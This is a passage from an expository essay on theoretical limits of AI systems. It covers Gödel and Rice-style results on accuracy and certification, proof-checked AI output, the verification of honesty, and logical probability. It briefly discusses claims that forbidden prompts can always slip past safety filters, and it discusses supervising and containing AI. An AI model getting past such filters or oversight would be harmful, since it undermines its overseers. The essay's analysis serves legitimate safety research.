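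1. It runs A to find out whether the Gödel program is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", it loops forever. Otherwise it stops.

An accurate A cannot answer "well-behaved", because the program would then loop and the answer would be false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this proof that the program is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer.

The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes never finish. Its Gödel program receives a program P and a text R that is supposed to record every step of A's examination of P. The Gödel program does not run A itself.

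1. If R is not a possible record of A examining P, the Gödel program stops.
2. If R ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, it runs P on the inputs P and R, then outputs "Not" followed by P's output.
3. If R ends with any other verdict, it outputs 0 and stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove two lemmas about the Gödel program. One is that it is well-behaved if A is accurate. Checking a record takes finitely many steps, and the Gödel program runs P only if A could have called P well-behaved. If A is accurate, any such P stops on every input, so the Gödel program stops too.

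By the other lemma, A can never declare the Gödel program well-behaved. If it did, and R recorded that verdict, then the program, given its own text and R, would have to output "Not" followed by its own output. This is impossible because no finite text equals itself with "Not" in front. The proof also assumes that A is accurate, although the lemma does not include this condition. If A were wrong about the program, the program could call itself forever without producing an output, and there would be no contradiction. The theorem is unaffected because it covers only accurate systems.

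The same approach works for planning problems. We can treat each snapshot of a running program as a position in a puzzle, each step as a move, and stopping as the goal. An accurate system must abstain on some unsolvable puzzle, even though people who trust the system can prove that the puzzle is unsolvable. If the system always finishes, there are also puzzles that people who trust it can prove solvable but the system cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to other properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever enters a harmful state.

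### Nearly T steps of work

Whether a program stops within T steps is decidable, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that an accurate system may need nearly T steps to answer, even when people who trust the system have a short proof of the answer.

For any time limit T, one can write a program that asks an AI system A whether the program, run on its own text, will stop within T steps. If A answers "does not stop in time", the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A answers "does not stop in time" only if that is true, so the program either stops after the limit or never stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can therefore conclude that the program does not stop within T steps.

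But if A gave this answer quickly, the program would stop quickly, and the answer would be false. Besides running A, the program takes only a fixed number of steps, c, so an accurate A must abstain if it runs for T − c steps or fewer. If T is 10¹⁵ and A performs a billion steps per second, A must run for more than eleven days before it can safely answer, although people can prove the answer in a paragraph. If A takes longer than T steps, it can truthfully answer that the program did not stop in time.

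The result also applies to finding routes through a network described by a short program. For some networks with about T points, the system needs nearly T steps to determine that no route connects two particular points, although a person who trusts the system has a short proof of this. Both questions are finite and therefore decidable, so the diagonal argument sets a minimum running time rather than showing undecidability.

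### Allowing some error

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that a system never be wrong, and require only that it be calibrated. Their definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one. It applies to each program separately and treats how often the system gives an answer as its confidence in that answer. If A answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". A program that uses no randomness halts with probability 0 or 1, so if it does halt, A must either answer "halts" at least 75% of the time or never give that answer.

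They prove that for every calibrated system A that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains. The program runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate how often A answers "halts". It loops forever if the estimate is more than half the time and stops if it is less.

| How often A answers "halts" | Program's probability of halting | Is A calibrated? |
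|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly half the time | At most 0.1, because the estimate rarely finishes | No |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 0.99 | No |
| Never | At least 0.99 | Possibly |

A calibrated A can therefore never answer "halts", although the program almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan infer that A must always abstain, but their proof does not cover the answer "does not halt". Since the program has at most a 0.01 probability of not halting, their definition would let A give that wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The proof therefore shows only that A fails to give the correct answer, which is a weaker claim than the theorem.

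The result does not cover a system that is calibrated only on average over many programs. Such a system could be badly wrong about this one program with little effect on its overall calibration.

### Accurate, trusted, human-level: pick two?

Panigrahy and Sharan write that any system can have at most two of the three properties, but giving up trust does not make an AI system any better.

Suppose everyone stops trusting an accurate system. Its answers stay the same, and it still cannot state that its Gödel program is well-behaved. But people can no longer prove this either, so the failure no longer counts against the system, which is now closer to human-level only because people know less.

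The people have an advantage over A because they assume that A is accurate, an assumption A itself lacks. Without it, they can prove only that if A is accurate, the Gödel program is well-behaved, and A may be able to prove this too. If the assumption is false, their proof fails, and A might call its Gödel program well-behaved and cause it to loop while they remain sure that it stops.

Giving the system the missing assumption leaves another program it cannot solve, just as adding axioms to Peano arithmetic left further gaps. A new system, A′, that assumes A is accurate can solve A's Gödel program but not its own. People who trust only A cannot solve the Gödel program for A′ either, so they, like the system, need a new assumption each time.

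Having a system assume its own accuracy would be worse. With the simplest version of its Gödel program, the system could use that assumption to prove that the program is well-behaved, and say so. The program would then loop, so the answer would be false and the assumption would have made the system inaccurate.

The definition of human-level is also so demanding that people can fail to meet it. Suppose Ben never says anything false, and his colleague Ana knows this. If someone asks both of them "Will Ben answer 'no' to this question?", Ana can correctly answer "no", but Ben cannot. Ben therefore does not reason at a human level by the theorem's standard for machines.

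Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition with an analogy to chess. They argue that a supposedly human-level system would lack some part of human ability if it struggled with positions that most players find easy. But that chess system would presumably struggle with similar positions too, while a Gödel program is built around one particular system. Another machine that assumes A is accurate can solve A's Gödel program as easily as a person can.

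They also answer several objections. They accept that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they reply that Gödel's and Turing's limits are also worst-case and still worth knowing, and that programs that call an AI system may become common as these systems grow more capable. Programs already call language models routinely, but few use a model to predict their own behavior and then do the opposite.

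The paper argues that a system improved by adding axioms or by training on its own Gödel program has a new blind spot. In response to the objection that human reasoning is limited and full of mistakes, the paper claims only that people who trust an accurate system can solve some problem that the system cannot. It does not claim that people are better reasoners overall or, as Lucas and Penrose do, that people can outdo every machine.

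The theorem would limit A less if A could still give a conditional answer, like the one about the 215-state machine and the consistency of ZF. A could then reply "this program is well-behaved if I am accurate", which is true and provable. Anyone who trusts A could conclude that the program is well-behaved, even though A could not say so itself.

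## Can outsiders certify that a system is truthful?

If a device only looks up stored products of one-digit numbers, an auditor could certify it by checking all hundred entries. No chatbot has such a short list of answers, and chatbots differ in design, so a regulator might want a program that reads any chatbot's code and reports whether that chatbot ever asserts a falsehood. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out such a program. The theorem doesn't stop auditors from certifying particular chatbots or customers from checking particular answers.

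### Rice's theorem

Suppose a program called Certifier reads the text of any assistant, always finishes, and correctly reports "truthful" or "untruthful". An assistant counts as truthful here if no question makes it assert a falsehood. We could then use Certifier to predict whether any program P stops. Given P, we write an assistant called Sleeper, which handles every question in the same way:

1. Sleeper runs P.
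2. If P stops, Sleeper asserts that 0 = 1.

If P runs forever, Sleeper never reaches the second step, so it asserts nothing and is truthful. If P stops, Sleeper asserts a falsehood in reply to every question. Certifier's verdict on Sleeper would therefore reveal whether P stops, without our having to run Sleeper. Turing proved that no program can predict this for every P, so Certifier cannot exist.

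Rice's theorem extends the argument to all semantic properties, which are properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input:

*If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.*

For the proof, let Silent be a program that never outputs anything, and let Talker be a program chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. Given a program P, we write a new program that runs P and, if P stops, then behaves like Talker. The new program has the same outputs as Silent if P runs forever and as Talker if P stops. Anyone who could always decide whether the new program has the property could therefore always find out whether P stops.

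The theorem rules out only a single checker that accepts every program, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. It also covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. A program can easily check whether another program's code is shorter than a million characters, because code length is not a semantic property.

### Certifying one system

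An auditor who examines one assistant doesn't need Certifier. For example, an auditor can read Searcher's code and confirm that it answers "yes" or "no" only after finding a proof, so it never asserts a falsehood if Peano arithmetic is sound. This argument covers infinitely many questions, and the auditor doesn't have to test any of them.

A single system can still be unpredictable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Such behavior need not undermine a guarantee of truthfulness. If we remove Searcher's time limit, no program can predict for every sentence whether Searcher will ever answer, but we still know that any answer it gives will be true.

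Auditors can also automate part of their work if they accept a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. The checker could report "truthful" when it finds a proof that an assistant is truthful, "untruthful" when it finds a question with a provably false answer, and "no verdict" when it runs out of time. If its axioms are sound, every verdict it gives is correct. Rice's theorem implies only that some assistants get no verdict.

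Giving the checker more time does not solve this. A program can list all proofs, but if a sentence has no proof, the checker may never be able to confirm that from the list. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, mistakenly treats the question of what a system can derive as decidable because a program can list the derivations.

Many programming languages have a checker that rejects any program that might try to add a number to a word. The checker cannot always determine whether the faulty instruction would ever run, so it also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite. A regulator could likewise license only assistants that receive a "truthful" verdict, but this would exclude some truthful ones.

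Testing gives much weaker assurance than a proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers checkers that look at finitely many answers and approve a system if all of them are correct. Any such checker would approve a system that stores correct answers to the test questions and gives wrong answers to all others. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every checker has this weakness, because a checker that finishes can inspect only finitely many answers. But an auditor who reads the code can reason about all the answers at once, as with Searcher.

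### Building in the guarantee

A system is easier to certify if its designers planned for certification. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and that developers don't have to build arbitrary programs. They can start with components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

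One of their designs is a filter that uses a judge, a program that examines a question and an answer and approves or rejects the answer. The system runs a model and then runs the judge on the model's answer. If the judge approves the answer, the system outputs it. Otherwise, the system outputs a fixed reply that the judge always approves, which for truthfulness could be "I don't know". The system therefore never outputs an answer that the judge rejects, however unreliable the model is, and an auditor has to examine only the filter and the judge.

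The filter works only if the model always finishes. Chatbots ensure this by cutting off any reply that reaches a fixed length. An agent, which calls a model repeatedly to carry out a longer task, also needs a limit on the total number of steps.

Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. In arithmetic, no judge can approve all true answers and reject all false ones. But a judge that approves only answers that come with a proof and "I don't know" would guarantee truthfulness, and the filtered system would be a faster version of Searcher. Some companies already filter their chatbots' output with a second trained model. Melo and colleagues point out that these filters resemble their own design but come with no proof that they work, because they depend on the quality and coverage of their training data.

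The paper's claim that making sure a system halts also makes its other properties decidable is too broad. It holds if one fixed limit on steps applies to every question, because the system can then read only a limited part of any question, which leaves finitely many cases. But it fails for systems that always finish but take longer over longer questions. Suppose we change Sleeper so that it replies to a question of n characters by running P for n steps. It asserts that 0 = 1 if P has stopped by then, and otherwise says "I don't know". This Sleeper always finishes, but it is truthful only if P never stops. No program can correctly certify or reject every assistant of this kind.

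### Checking the answer instead of the system

A customer often needs to know only whether a particular answer is true. If the answer comes with a formal proof, a small program can check it, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Rice's theorem does not apply, because checking a proof is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucinations therefore don't matter when language models write proofs.

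Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is a large example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could read all of this carefully, but Lean can check every step, so the result's trustworthiness doesn't depend on whether Claude is right about anything else.

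Self-proving models extend this idea to answers that come without an ordinary written proof. Developers train such a model to convince a fixed checker that each answer is correct, sometimes over several rounds of questions.

Proofs can also show that an action is safe. In a method called proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. Gumbau Mezquita lists this method among the ways to contain a powerful AI system, and notes that the system could not take a safe action if the proof was too complex for the checker. Similarly, an assistant that has to prove its answers must withhold some correct ones.

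A supervisor that requires proofs can be far simpler than the AI system it supervises. The small core of HOL Light, for example, can check proofs from a system far more capable than itself. This is an objection to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only an artificial general intelligence could adequately supervise another one, which would mean that every supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, without end.

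### Proofs about 123 software libraries

No single method can determine for every program whether it will ever crash, but it is still possible to prove properties of particular programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

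The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

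OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, could make a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to these questions, because the 64-megabyte limit leaves finitely many possible inputs. But the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them one by one. The proofs had to cover them all by general reasoning, as an auditor of Searcher has to.

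A proof that a program never crashes does not show that its output is correct. A library could decompress every file into nonsense without crashing. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, Claude went further and proved that the code conforms to the published standard.

The proofs also concern a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor family much less common than x86, which most personal computers use. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Claude's proofs, this proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code.

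Software outside the proof can still contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher fuzzed a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

The October project is strong evidence that Rice's theorem does not prevent large-scale certification of particular programs, but much weaker evidence that anyone could certify a chatbot. Programmers wrote the libraries' code for definite purposes, which a proof can follow step by step. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, and usually nobody knows what each one contributes.

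### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita uses a result that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to answer the objection that real computers avoid Rice's theorem because their memory is finite. The result concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. For example, the runners in a race form a finite structure if we relate each runner to everyone who finished behind them. If there are no ties, the sentence "somebody finished last" is true of every such race, but it could be false with infinitely many runners.

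*No program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.*

The theorem holds for sentences built from "not", "and", "there is" and the names of relations, as long as at least one relation connects two objects. It follows from Turing's theorem:

1. For any program P, we can write a sentence R that is true of a structure only if its objects form a complete record of a run of P that ends with P stopping.
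2. Some finite structure makes R true exactly when P stops. Therefore, "not R" is true in every finite structure exactly when P never stops.
3. Suppose a program could list the sentences that are true in every finite structure. We could run P while watching the list. Eventually, either P would stop or "not R" would appear, so we would always find out whether P stops. This is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of an AI system's hardware and argues that a safety certificate has to cover all of them. But an auditor usually has to certify one system that runs on known hardware. Gumbau Mezquita concedes in a corollary that this case is decidable by searching through everything that can happen on that hardware, although the search might take impossibly long.

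Even a certificate for all finite machines could exist. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but particular sentences, like the one about the last runner, can be easy to prove. The theorem is therefore an obstacle only for a regulator who wants one method that can determine, for any safety rule, whether all possible machines follow it.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

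Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced AI system needs such a broad certificate because it could rewrite itself into almost any other system. The paper models this with a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, under certain conditions, no program can decide in every case whether the successor will have the same safety status as the original, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. This theorem is correct, and it applies Rice's theorem to the property "has a successor with the same status".

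The paper then infers that even when we know a system is safe, no program can predict whether its successor will be safe. This does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input. The rule replaces each program with one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so a program can predict its safety correctly by always printing "unsafe".

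The further conclusion that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate is false. Suppose Searcher doubles its time limit every day. Its behavior never settles, because it keeps answering questions that it could not answer before. But it still answers "yes" or "no" only when it has found a proof, so an auditor can certify all its future versions today.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, such as doubling a time limit, and that this restriction would reduce a system's capacity to improve itself. The paper does establish that no single method can correctly approve or reject every change that any system might make to itself.

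### Are complex answers harder to certify?

Two recent papers base their claims on the Kolmogorov complexity of texts, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits is likely to print them.

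In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a version of Gödel's theorem about this measure. For any sound theory whose axioms a program can list, there is a number n such that the theory cannot prove any particular text to have a complexity greater than n. Suppose the theory could prove that a particular text has a complexity of more than a billion characters. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs, stops at the first proof of such a claim, and prints the text it is about. The program would need only the search instructions and the number one billion, which takes ten digits to write. It would therefore be far shorter than a billion characters, so the theory would have proved a false claim, which a sound theory cannot do.

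Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to records that contain an input, an AI system's output and a policy the output should follow. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no sound theory of this kind can prove a sentence of the form "this record complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n". Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a certain complexity.

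The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Chaitin's argument shows only that the claim about complexity can't be proved, and a certificate doesn't need that claim. Suppose the outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the policy requires the last digit to be 0. Half of all outputs comply, including some very complex ones, and a checker can certify each by looking at its last digit.

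Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the paper's conclusion. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof that the verifier accepts. If no such proof existed for some compliant outputs, the system could not attach one to them.

Hasan credits *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a paper by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a key inspiration. The paper considers filters meant to block forbidden prompts, and claims to prove that some forbidden prompts will get past any filter. However, the proof shows that the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is unprovable, where x is a forbidden prompt. A filter has to determine whether x is forbidden, not how complex it is. The claim also cannot be true of every filter, because a filter that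 blocks every prompt would let no forbidden prompt through, though it would be useless.

Vassilev adds a version of the theorem for real chatbots, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list all the forbidden ones. Vassilev claims that there is a true statement the checker cannot prove. But in one case of the proof, the statement about complexity is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as support for the theorem, even though a sound checker should fail to prove a false statement.

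### From words to formulas

A proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ fails for all positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone translating the theorem into Lean wrote "some" instead of "all", the result would be trivial, since 1ⁿ + 1ⁿ is not 1ⁿ. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake. Fermat's statement is short enough for mathematicians to compare with the Lean version by eye, but the specification of a large program may run to thousands of lines.

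Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found many such errors in CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. They used AI agents to audit the benchmark's 161 formal specifications. Of these, 80 were arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted them. An informal description can also have several reasonable readings, and Sosso and colleagues found that the benchmark's scoring fails when an AI system chooses a different one from the official specification.

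Mistakes also occur in security software. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports an error in the formal specification that the company Cryspen wrote for ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys. The error had been in the file since its first version, in August 2024. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification could have exposed the mismatch, but the project's settings made the proof tool accept that part without proof. The project's documentation still listed that part as verified.

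The programmer who had introduced the error, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, is also Cryspen's chief research scientist. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he writes that developers should describe exactly what they verify, against which specifications, and under which trust assumptions. He adds that Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation accordingly. Keles (2026) makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

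AI has made proofs easier to produce, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalize some of the company's code in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

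Certifying that a system is truthful about everyday claims is harder still. A sentence of arithmetic is already formal, but "this medicine is safe during pregnancy" is not. Somebody would have to specify the dose, the stage of pregnancy and the level of risk that counts as safe. Even then, researchers can't derive the medicine's effects on patients from axioms, so they have to learn them from trials and medical records.

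An auditor could prove a narrower claim, such as that every dose an assistant states matches the hospital's official list. Pharmacists would still have to make sure the list is right. This difficulty is unrelated to undecidability and would remain even if Certifier existed.

### Certifying honesty

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which depend solely on a program's inputs and outputs. Honesty also depends on what a system believes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose two assistants give identical answers to every question, and both say that a certain bridge is safe. One has stored the sentence "the bridge is safe" and repeats it. The other has stored "the bridge is unsafe" and reverses it before replying. If the stored sentences are the assistants' beliefs, only the first assistant is honest, but no series of questions could reveal the difference.

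No program can check every possible assistant for honesty, at least if an assistant counts as believing what it has stored. For any program P, we can write an assistant that runs P and, if P stops, states the opposite of a sentence it has stored. A checker that could always tell whether such an assistant ever lies could also tell whether P ever stops, which no program can do for every P. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, but it also needs the assumption about belief.

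Rice's theorem covers only questions about a program's input-output behavior. Whether an AI system ever reaches a certain internal state is a different kind of question, because two systems can produce the same outputs while passing through different internal states. Melo and colleagues overlook this distinction when they list it among the questions the theorem covers. No program can answer it for every system, but showing this takes a separate argument.

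If researchers instead define a system's beliefs as the answers it gives under fixed questioning, honesty depends only on outputs, so Rice's theorem again rules out a checker that works for all programs.

Under either definition, an auditor may still be able to certify one particular system. If an assistant stores its beliefs as readable sentences, the auditor can examine the code that turns them into replies. A neural network doesn't store readable sentences, so the auditor first has to work out which patterns among its billions of numbers, if any, count as beliefs, and Rice's theorem doesn't affect how hard that is.

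## Do degrees of belief get round the theorems?

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not said anything false if the day stays dry. An assistant could treat hard mathematical questions the same way. For example, no one has proved whether the six-state Turing machine Antihydra ever stops. An assistant could give a 0.1% probability that it does, instead of answering "no" or "I don't know".

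The forecaster lacks information about the atmosphere, whereas the assistant has a complete description of Antihydra and lacks only a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this second kind of uncertainty logical, and points out that ordinary probability theory does not allow it. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so in arithmetic "1 + 1 = 2" implies all of them. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved.

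### Certainty about every truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted to assign probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough for all of science, in a way that could serve as the design for a learning machine. Science uses arithmetic, so one might start by giving every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir noted in 1982 that this fails badly. No program can compute such probabilities, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. Mercier and colleagues give a short proof:

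1. Suppose a formula of arithmetic defines an assignment of probabilities that gives every truth a 1.
2. If A is false, "not A" is true and has probability 1, so A has probability 0.
3. A sentence therefore has probability 1 exactly when it is true. The formula "x has probability 1" then defines truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

To get round this problem, Gaifman and Snir proposed calling a probability assignment definable if arithmetic can define the probabilities it gives to simple statements about observations, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". In their system, these probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the simple statements contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, although arithmetic was included to assign probabilities to more complex hypotheses.

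A rule that looks harmless causes the same trouble. It sets the probability of "every number has property A" to the limit of the probabilities that 0 has the property, that 0 and 1 both have it, that 0, 1 and 2 all have it, and so on.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it for each even number, so every finite list of cases has probability 1. The limit as the list grows is also 1, so the rule gives the conjecture probability 1 whether or not anyone can prove it. Mercier and colleagues repeat this step for more complex sentences. They show that if probabilities obey the rule and the usual laws of probability, and every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, then every truth must have probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0.

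### Certainty about what is provable

Mercier and colleagues therefore replace the rule with weaker requirements. A sentence must have probability 1 if Peano arithmetic proves it. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that at least one is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

We can meet these requirements by going through a list of all sentences. We accept each sentence if it is consistent with Peano arithmetic plus the sentences already accepted, and otherwise accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. A program can approach this assignment by revising its choices whenever it finds a contradiction, though it never marks a choice as final. To get values between 0 and 1, we can average several assignments built from different starting points.

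This is progress for Putnam's project, but it does little for truthfulness. If the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" comes first in the list, the procedure accepts it, because by Gödel's second theorem the sentence does not contradict the axioms. The resulting assignment meets both requirements but gives probability 1 to a false sentence.

A program also cannot compute any assignment that meets the requirements. If it could, it could build a theory by going through the sentences one by one and adding either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. At least one option always works, and the program could find it by calculating the probabilities accurately enough. Since contradictions have probability 0, the resulting theory would be consistent. It would also be complete and include Peano arithmetic, and a program could list its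 axioms. Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem proves that no such theory exists.

### "My probability is below one half"

An assistant that states probabilities will also be asked about those probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked how much a system of probabilities can express about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop where the work began, described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, under which a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. According to the passage quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

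The four start with coherent probabilities, which are those we could get by weighting complete, consistent theories and adding up the weights of the theories that contain a given sentence. They then add a symbol P to the language, meant to stand for these same probabilities. Their reflection principle connects the symbol with what it stands for:

*If the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "a < P(A) < b" has probability 1.*

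Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1/2". If the system gave G probability 0.4, it would be certain that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5. It would then be certain that G is true, so G would have probability 1, not 0.4. If the probability were 0.6, the system would be certain that G is false, so G would have probability 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 1/2.

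If G's probability is 1/2, the principle makes the system certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and within every other such interval around 1/2. None of these statements settles whether the probability is below 1/2, so the system can stay undecided about G. If it were also certain that the probability is exactly 1/2, it would be certain that G is false, and the contradiction would return. The post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that this small uncertainty about its own probabilities keeps the system consistent.

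An outsider who knows that the system gives G a probability of exactly 1/2 can see that G is false. Because the system is undecided, it neither asserts G nor recognizes that G is false. It is in the same position as an assistant that has to abstain when asked whether it will answer "no".

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, show that a little exact self-knowledge is enough for a contradiction. They start with basic rules for probability, including one that gives probability 1 to anything the system proves. They then add as an axiom the principle that if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1. A sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is not 1 then leads to a contradiction, by nearly the same steps as for Chalmers's reasoner. They note that the principle could still hold of a system's probabilities.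 The contradiction comes from letting the system use it as an axiom.

### A proof without a recipe

It remains to show that some assignment satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence at once, not just for G. The proof takes any coherent assignment and asks which new assignments would be certain of all the true interval statements about it. For G alone, this works as follows:

| Present probability of G | What the new assignment is certain of | New probability of G |
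|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | The present value is below 1/2, so G is true | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | The present value is in every interval around 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | The present value is above 1/2, so G is false | 0 |

An assignment satisfies the principle if it is among its own permitted successors. In the table, only the value 1/2 qualifies. To show that such an assignment exists for all sentences together, Christiano and his coauthors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees one if every assignment has at least one permitted successor, any mixture of two permitted successors is also permitted, and the permitted successors have no abrupt breaks as the assignment changes.

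Kakutani's theorem shows that the point exists but not how to find it. If the underlying theory includes Peano arithmetic, no program could compute the assignment anyway, because it would have to meet the two requirements that Mercier and colleagues proved no program can meet.

### No trust in its own coherence

These probabilities satisfy the reflection principle, but the system cannot be certain that they do. The *Walkthrough* reports that such certainty would lead to a contradiction. A later, stronger result concerns the sentence R, "P is coherent, and the reflection principle holds for every sentence". A coherent system that satisfies the principle must give R a probability of exactly 0.

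To prove this, we use a sentence H that is true exactly when "R and H" is less probable than R.

1. Suppose R and H are both true. Some fraction then lies between the two probabilities that H compares. By the reflection principle, the system is certain which side of this fraction each of them is on, so it is certain of H. But then "R and H" is exactly as probable as R, which contradicts H. So if R is true, H is false.
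2. Step 1 is a proof, so the system gives "R and H" probability 0.
3. Suppose R has a probability above 0. Then "R and H" really is less probable than R. Since the system satisfies the reflection principle, it is certain of this, and therefore certain of H. That makes "R and H" as probable as R, which contradicts step 2.

R is true, since the system is coherent and satisfies the principle. The system therefore gives probability 0 to a true sentence about itself. If an assistant built on these probabilities answered "no" to every question where it gave "yes" probability 0, it would break its promise never to assert a falsehood.

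Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own consistency, but the theory can at least leave the question open. Here the system cannot leave R open, because it gives R probability zero. It also cannot take R as a working assumption in the usual way, because conditioning on R would mean dividing by that zero.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at MIRI, took an approach that a program can carry out. They imagine a market in which people trade shares in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. Every day a slow source of proofs publishes more theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

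Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Once the proof appeared, each new share would bring a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, although the trader had risked only the cost of the shares bought before the proof.

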